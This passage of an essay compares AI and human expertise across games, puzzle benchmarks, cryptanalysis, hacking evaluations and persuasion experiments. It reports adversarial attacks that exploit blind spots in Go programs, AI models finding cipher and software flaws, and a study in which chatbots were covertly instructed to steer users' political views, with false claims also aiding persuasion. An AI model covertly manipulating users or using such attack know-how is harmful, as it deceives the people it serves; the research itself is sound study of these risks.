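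In a 60-move game, a blitz player has five minutes to think, while the players in Jerusalem had two hours. Leela played fast in both cases, so only the humans had more time. Leela's lead in blitz therefore comes partly from speed, which is more like having extra workers than like reasoning better.

The estimates also show roughly how much memorised openings help. Fischer Random chess shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, so players can't rely on opening moves they have studied. By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, people then need about 100 more rating points to break even. By this measure, experience of the standard opening position helps a strong player, but much less than an extra rook does.

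### The grandmaster who practised

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat another version of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without its queen, and its opponent played without one knight. Leela scored over 86% against strong players during the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move to the original limit of three minutes per player.

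International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only one player had a winning score. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won 20 to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32.

Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said it had helped to play many one-minute games against the versions of Leela that start without a queen. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one meant for rook odds. It also doesn't learn between games, whereas Xiong could study its habits. His rating was high enough that he might have won eventually anyway, but other grandmasters tried and failed.

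These results make titotal's extra queen look less secure than it was against Stockfish. By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master to break even in blitz against a version of Leela trained to play without its queen. titotal would probably lose badly under those conditions, though a slower game would help him.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they remove a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Even without search, its network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and search makes it much stronger than the best humans.

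The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also query KataGo's network for its likely next moves. It first learned to beat KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, which found a better trick.

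The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment. Yet the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it.

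Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, then learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

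Idealised self-play eventually reaches an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently stopped far short of one, probably because it played only against itself. If both players misjudge rings of stones in the same way, neither will try to exploit the mistake, so the network will never lose a game because of it. Millions of games can therefore leave out a situation that a different kind of opponent would create on purpose.

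This victory depended on experience. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding the weakness. The attacking program found it through extensive practice against KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that KataGo's own training took. But people could apply the idea after studying a few games, and experts can easily teach novices to defend against it. In this respect, people learned from far fewer examples than KataGo did, even though KataGo usually beats them.

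Chess programs also have blind spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of a blocked position where one side has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for the side with more pieces. This seldom helps its human opponents because such positions are rare and hard to reach. A program can therefore dominate people without being better in every position, as long as they can't steer the game toward its weaknesses.

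### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings of stones. This stopped the original attacker, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

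| Defence | Results of new attackers |
|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions | Won 91% at 512 positions per move; another attacker won 56% against a newer network at 65,536 |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attackers and KataGo | Won 81% at 512 positions per move; another attacker won 42% at 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | Won 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

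Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The exception was the attacker that won 91% of its games, which got KataGo to give away two stones and then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. The third defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, to test whether that type caused the weakness by focusing too much on small areas of the board. The new program had the same weakness, so self-play is the more likely cause.

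The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the second defence won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Finding the attacks in the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and training a successful attacker often took much less computing power than training the program it beat.

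None of the three defences stopped every new attacker, and people could still carry out several of the attacks by hand. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted article from July 2024, quotes Wu calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while opponents search for its weaknesses. Continued learning would remove one of the attackers' main advantages, the chance to practise against an unchanging KataGo.

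### Why games are an easy case

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players can see the whole position, so they are among the contests where better reasoning should give an advantage fastest. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players hide their cards, but poker also has fixed rules that allow unlimited practice.

In all of these contests, the program had at least as much experience as its opponent. Even the specialised odds networks, which were already strong at chess, needed at least 100,000 practice games to adapt to a small change in the starting position. In a field that produces one result a month, that much practice would take more than 8,000 years without parallel trials or simulation. General-purpose language models are a better test of what reasoning can do without so much practice, because they can attempt games that their developers never trained them to play.

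## General-purpose AI models in unfamiliar games

A language model can attempt any game that someone can describe to it or show it. Several tests from 2026 use games that researchers invented for them. None of the players has practised these games, so the results depend mostly on how well each player reasons and how quickly it learns.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by François Chollet. It applies his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of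 each game is easy, and later levels add new rules to the earlier ones.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

The scoring measures sample efficiency. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

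(h/a)²,

where h/a cannot count for more than 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, which makes it harder to match than the performance of a typical person.

ARC Prize also published a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human solutions. It needs no reasoning, because each game responds to the same moves in the same way every time. The official scores come from private games, for which AI developers have no solutions.

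### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their games to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out how that helped them win. Their second-hand experience of other games sometimes hurt them, because they mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense there. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did. It kept the theory on the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

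By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5's result was closer to matching people on three games in ten and failing the rest than to finishing every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, which would give the same score. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even in games they could finish.

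Opus 5 may have had relevant practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 described the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

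Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the result on the less familiar game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained. The same doubt applies to every later model, since these models had probably never encountered the private games but may have been trained on many similar ones.

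Memory accounts for another part of the rise. ARC Prize's standard set-up discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to everyone and were not created for this test.

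GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that the amount of reasoning mattered little when the model had those tools, since it scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning. Without them, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. The version with memory is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play these games.

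Newer models have done even better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most recent scores under the standard set-up, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists each model's best score.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard set-up | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
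| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### How much faster than people?

With its memory tools and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Comparing total actions probably understates the model's advantage in learning, because even a player who knows the rules must take some actions. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions to solve, and a typical person uses 50. The person uses 30 actions on exploration and mistakes. A model that finishes in 25 uses only 5, so it needs a sixth as much experience to learn the level, although it takes half as many actions in total. ARC Prize does not separate necessary actions from exploration and mistakes, so the real ratio is unknown.

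The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. People might also need fewer actions if they could spend hours studying the screen between moves.

ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people who are also new to its games. It shows that a model can learn a small, unfamiliar game faster than most people, but not that it can beat someone who already knows the game. A person who had practised one of these games for a week could memorise a near-perfect solution, which a first-time player could at best equal.

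The games also have no opponent who learns. Some contain guards or moving patrols, but these follow fixed rules, and nothing moves while the player is thinking. Once a model has worked out how a guard moves, it can rely on that knowledge for the rest of the game, whereas a human guard might adapt. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are much simpler than the real world, where goals and rules are open-ended.

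### Newly invented card games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models play more than 40,000 matches of two-player card games with betting, in which one side wins what the other loses. They wrote a program that generates these games by combining deals, bets, auctions, swaps and peeks at random, and discards games that are badly unbalanced or too long. They chose 50 varied games out of 2,000 for the matches.

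One of the games uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, pays three to enter and receives three cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw another card. Depending on the cards, there may also be a round in which both players secretly choose to press, hold or bluff, and an offer to swap a card. At the end, each hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. If the ranks run from 10 to 13, a king is worth the same as a ten, so a player who relies on habits from ordinary poker will overvalue it.

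The models received the full rules, unlike in ARC-AGI-3. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from a better position. The result of a match is the number of chips one model gains minus the number the other gains. Shadarevian and colleagues then estimated a strength for each model, so that on average

result = strength of the first model − strength of the second.

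| Model | Strength, in chips per game |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 |

The top four are too close to rank with confidence. This is surprising because GPT-5.4 scored only 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. Discovering rules therefore seems to be quite a separate ability from playing well once someone has explained them. Alternatively, many of the card games may be so easy that strong players get similar results.

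Harder games separate the models more. The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 chips, or 1.7 times as large, on the eight most complex. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them lowers the ratio to 1.35. The better models gained most where the value of a move depends on what happens later in the deal. But the six best models were too close to rank even on the hardest games, so the wider gap is mostly between strong models and weak ones.

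### Close to perfect play

No people took part in the tournament, but Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the games and used it as a standard of perfect play. Five leading models broke even against it, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In these games, a veteran who had spent many years perfecting an equilibrium strategy would have no advantage, on average, over a leading model that had just read the rules.

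A player that breaks even against an equilibrium strategy can still lose to other opponents. The strongest models almost always chose the same action in the same situation instead of randomising, which opponents could exploit. The resulting loss seems to be small. An opponent who exploited these habits at one decision, with equilibrium play everywhere else, would gain about 0.06 chips per deal. Exploiting all the habits together might gain more.

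The 27 games are also among the simpler ones. The most complex games are too large to solve on one computer, so nobody knows how far the models are from perfect play in those games.

### Knowing the opponent

In another experiment, models played against fixed programs, sometimes with a full description of the program's strategy and sometimes without one. Having the description improved their results by 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). That is slightly more than the difference in strength between GPT-6 Astra, the best of the twelve models, and Gemma 4 31B, which came eighth.

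Five of these games were simple enough to calculate the best possible reply to each program. On a scale where 0 is the worst reply and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it had a description of the program's strategy and 0.81 when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from about 1 to 0.71. Playing without the description is something like being a newcomer who lacks a veteran's years of studying an opponent. In that position, good reasoning got both models most of the way to the best reply.

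The models gained little from reasoning about their opponents. Shadarevian and colleagues used another language model to grade the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Planning ahead was associated with better results in games where later play matters, and so was reasoning about hidden cards in games where hidden cards matter. Reasoning about the opponent was not, probably because each match lasted a single deal against an anonymous opponent and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals, so there was very little to learn. In the 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, language models did learn to exploit predictable programs.

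Skill at these games carried over to others. Shadarevian and colleagues built six new games with the same software: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The ranking of ten models across the six correlated at 0.95 with their ranking on the original 50. A popular ranking of general ability predicted the new results less well. The models therefore seem to have some general strategic skill, although all the games came from the same designers.

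### How much familiar words help

The rules of a new game may still use familiar words. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) measured how much this helps models. They gave them the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked what the position would be after a series of moves. In some versions, they replaced words such as "cell" and "capture" with random strings, neutral labels or unrelated nouns.

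Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got the position after five moves exactly right 73% of the time with the original words. Accuracy fell to 64% when random strings replaced those words, and to 52% when unrelated nouns such as "chair" did. Most of the model's success therefore came from following the rules, but familiar words helped, and misleading words lowered accuracy more than meaningless ones.

The same model gave the correct position after a single move 96% of the time, but small errors built up quickly. When asked to list every legal move in a chess position, it produced a complete and correct list only 15% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues tested only whether the models could apply the rules, but a player who loses track of the board will also struggle to win.

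### Chess, Go and poker

General-purpose models have done much worse in games where people and specialised programs have extensive experience. In August 2025, Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle with Google DeepMind, had language models play chess using only text. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the winner, OpenAI's o3, an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, Grok 4, 1395. A program needs a rating of about 3000 to enter the main computer championship. The two rating scales are not exactly the same, but if they were, o3 would score about one point in 1,900 games against a program rated 3000.

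These models had probably read far more about chess than any grandmaster, yet o3 played at the level of a club player. Reading about chess did not make up for lacking the practice that specialised programs get.

Go allows a more direct comparison of reasoning and experience. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 positions as lists of moves and asked for the next move. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the moves, ten at most, that the Go program KataGo had suggested. They also trained a small language model, LoGos, on about ten million positions analysed by KataGo, along with expert commentary and general reasoning problems. They then trained it further by trial and error, judging its moves against KataGo's analysis.

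| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 83.8% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | 63.2% | 34.3% |
| LoGos, small version | 40.0% | 23.4% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 was much worse than LoGos at Go, despite being much better at mathematics and programming. It also scored far below a program that imitates human beginners, which got 67.4%. A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average, so random choice would score around 4%. The general models did better than that, so they had some skill at the game, but a large advantage in reasoning on other problems did not make up for a lack of training in Go.

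The test may exaggerate the gap. A model that receives a list of 141 moves has to reconstruct the board before it can think about strategy, and it may fail at that step. LoGos had practised reading positions in this form. A fairer test would show both models the board and let the better reasoner use paper or a computer to keep track of the position.

The models in these chess and Go tests are also more than a year old, while the best results on unfamiliar games come from the autumn of 2026. The age of the models may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between results on familiar and unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about half a year, and general models may have improved at chess and Go as well.

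*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings in February and played much better than the previous generation. Game Arena had also added two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and Werewolf, a game of deception in which players talk to one another. The rankings compare language models with one another, so first place does not show that a model could beat a strong human. Libratus, a specialised program, had beaten top professionals at the same kind of poker years earlier.

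Texas hold'em is far larger than the 27 card games in which leading models matched perfect play. A player can work through the possibilities in a tiny poker game, but in the full game even a very good reasoner has to approximate. Specialised programs have improved their approximations over an enormous number of practice hands.

### Models that write their own programs

A language model can put its reasoning into a program that searches through possible moves, instead of choosing every move itself. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. One part of the code controls which lines of play to explore and how to use the results, in the same way for every game. Another part contains advice about a particular game, which a language model writes from that game's rules.

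The language model repeatedly proposes changes to the code, and the system tests them by playing games and keeps the versions that do well. When progress against an opponent levels off, the current champion becomes the next opponent. Li and colleagues compared the resulting search methods with 15 established ones on more than 400 games, giving each the same computing power. The new methods consistently ranked near the top, including on games the system had not used during development, and one of them came first in all four groups of tests.

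This success combines reasoning with a great deal of automated practice. The practice produced a better way of searching rather than skill at one game, so the improvement remained useful when the game changed. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a learning method that works in many games and a trained player that can move from one game to another. AlphaZero's learning method worked in many games, but its trained players could not move between them. The 15 rival methods were also general-purpose, and beating them is much easier than beating Stockfish at chess.

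Such a search needs a simulator, which requires knowing the rules. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the rules first, but writing programs helps there too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the model got a second attempt at games on which it had done badly, but the increase is probably too large for these factors to explain.

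A much less powerful model can benefit from the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It tested ideas in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder designed the system for this contest, so some of its success came from a person's knowledge of what kind of game to expect.

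GPT-6 Astra needed less guidance. ARC Prize let the model run its own code in a maze game with guards, and it wrote one program to find its way through, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth program checked whether the predictions matched what happened on the screen. The guards followed fixed rules, so the predictions stayed accurate once the model had worked those rules out.

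## AI models against professionals in security, persuasion and trade

A language model that attacks a cipher, argues with a voter or runs a shop was trained on much of what professionals in these fields have written. This gives it a great deal of second-hand experience, though it has no professional experience of its own. When a model beats professionals, the reason could be better reasoning, knowledge from a wider range of texts or faster work.

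### An attack on a cipher that experts had reviewed

A digital signature scheme lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK is an experimental one designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

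The researcher who worked with Mythos knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Mythos got much more of its expertise from published work. It began with an extensive review of the literature, where earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether anyone could. Mythos found a way to do so, but without the literature it would have had to prove the earlier results itself.

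Comparing Mythos's sixty hours with the reviewers' two years is not a fair test of speed, because the reviewers were not working on HAWK full time and Mythos ran as several agents at once. Having several agents also helped because one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

In a second project, the literature seems to have held Mythos back. A researcher asked it to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used block cipher. At first it found nothing and concluded that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher told it to look for new ideas, and later sent a few short messages to stop it from settling for simple attacks or switching to another cipher. Within days, it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version with seven of the usual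 ten rounds of scrambling. Experienced researchers often know which problems are hopeless, but they are sometimes wrong, and Mythos apparently picked up their pessimism from the literature without having failed at the problem itself.

Cryptography suits a newcomer in two ways. A published design stays the same while the attacker works, like the frozen copy of KataGo that the Go researchers attacked, and its designers can respond only afterwards. The attacker can also test some ideas in private. Mythos could check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. But the AES attack is still far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

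Anthropic describes these as the strongest attacks it has found, so they are not typical. Several of its other results are on heavily weakened ciphers, such as one reduced to 6 of its 32 rounds, and some are less than tenfold improvements. Expert review is also less reliable at catching flaws than it sounds. In an earlier round of the same government effort, people found that another candidate could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

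### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Most hacking targets mistakes in software rather than the mathematics of ciphers. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI distinguishes two skills a hacker needs, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. It combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure the second skill. On this combined measure, the AI model Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

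The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, the number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline that month and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

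Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new class of flaw. Another partner, Palo Alto Networks, said the leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These reports suggest that the models matched the professionals' skill and greatly exceeded their speed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the models and check their findings.

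Unlike code, the people who defend a network can notice an intruder and lock it out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could seriously threaten well-defended systems. The institute's results are therefore better evidence of how fast a model can break into a vulnerable network than of how it would do against an alert opponent.

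### Training without the hacking material

The Chinese company Moonshot has come close to running an experiment on the value of domain knowledge. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Moonshot wanted to limit misuse because anyone can download the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed the material from two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

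Moonshot also trained a version with the material left in and tested both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81.0% |
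| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material included | 90.5% |

The full version solved 57.2 points more than Kimi K3, and the version without the material achieved 47.7 of those points, or 83%. That may be too generous, because gains get harder as a score approaches 100%. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of success, which rise from 0.5 to 4.3 without the material and to 9.5 with it. On a logarithmic scale, the first step is

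ln(4.3/0.5) / ln(9.5/0.5) ≈ 73%

of the total. By either measure, the model owed most of its improvement to training that was not specifically about hacking. The specialised material still mattered, since removing it doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

This is only a rough test of general ability against domain knowledge. Both versions were built on Kimi K3, whose training data presumably included a lot about security, so the 81% score came from a model that already had some knowledge of hacking. General coding practice is also closely related to hacking. A programmer who turns to hacking already knows how software works and where it tends to break, and is much less of a newcomer than a good chess player would be.

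Kimi K3 may also be a misleading starting point. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the best closed models beat K3 more because they are reliable on long tasks and recover from setbacks than because they have better basic security knowledge. More general training could plausibly improve both reliability and recovery. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links K3's poor results to an American official's accusation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If K3 was worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest, some of the later rise was only catching up. Moonshot also designed and ran the test.

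### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Persuasion is harder to practise alone than hacking because it requires another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

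The human persuaders had very different backgrounds, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift in opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None required | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
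| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | An average of 8.9 years of competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The canvassers did no better than online workers whom the researchers had picked through a tournament after about 13 conversations. These workers were the top tenth of more than a thousand people, so natural ability may have made up for the canvassers' practice from thousands of conversations. But canvassers usually talk to people in person, and they may have used little of what they had learned when typing arguments about policy.

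Coaching did not help the debaters much either. They could chat with the model, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily have been luck. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

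### Speed, facts and skill

The models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed, the difference in performance between the models and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. The models' whole lead over the best humans depended on delivering more text in the same time.

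The longer messages contained more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation for an unrestricted model and about 12 for a slowed one. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

The debaters may have persuaded people more with each claim. Coaching raised their number of claims by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five per conversation. The slowed models made more than twice as many claims and only tied with them. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models, although this difference could be due to chance. A model can recall facts about almost any policy from its training, while the debaters had about 16 hours of paid research. If persuasion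 depends on the number of facts, the models won partly by drawing on other people's experience.

Some of the rules slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The contest was also only mildly adversarial, since nobody in the conversation argued for the other side. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates, which are closer to a real contest, between Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters chose the winners. The model won 51.2%, about what an evenly matched opponent would win.

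Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the models' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was gone when the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later.

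### Persuasion without an audience

Outside an experiment, a persuader must first get people to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These chatbots were to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

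Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the covert effect could be zero.

The chatbot had few openings. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen it mention basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it connects to so many everyday ones. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. If all of the effect came from these users, it was

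0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

standard deviations each, still only about a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. So the lack of openings explains part of the gap, and the rest may be because a remark in passing persuades less than a full argument.

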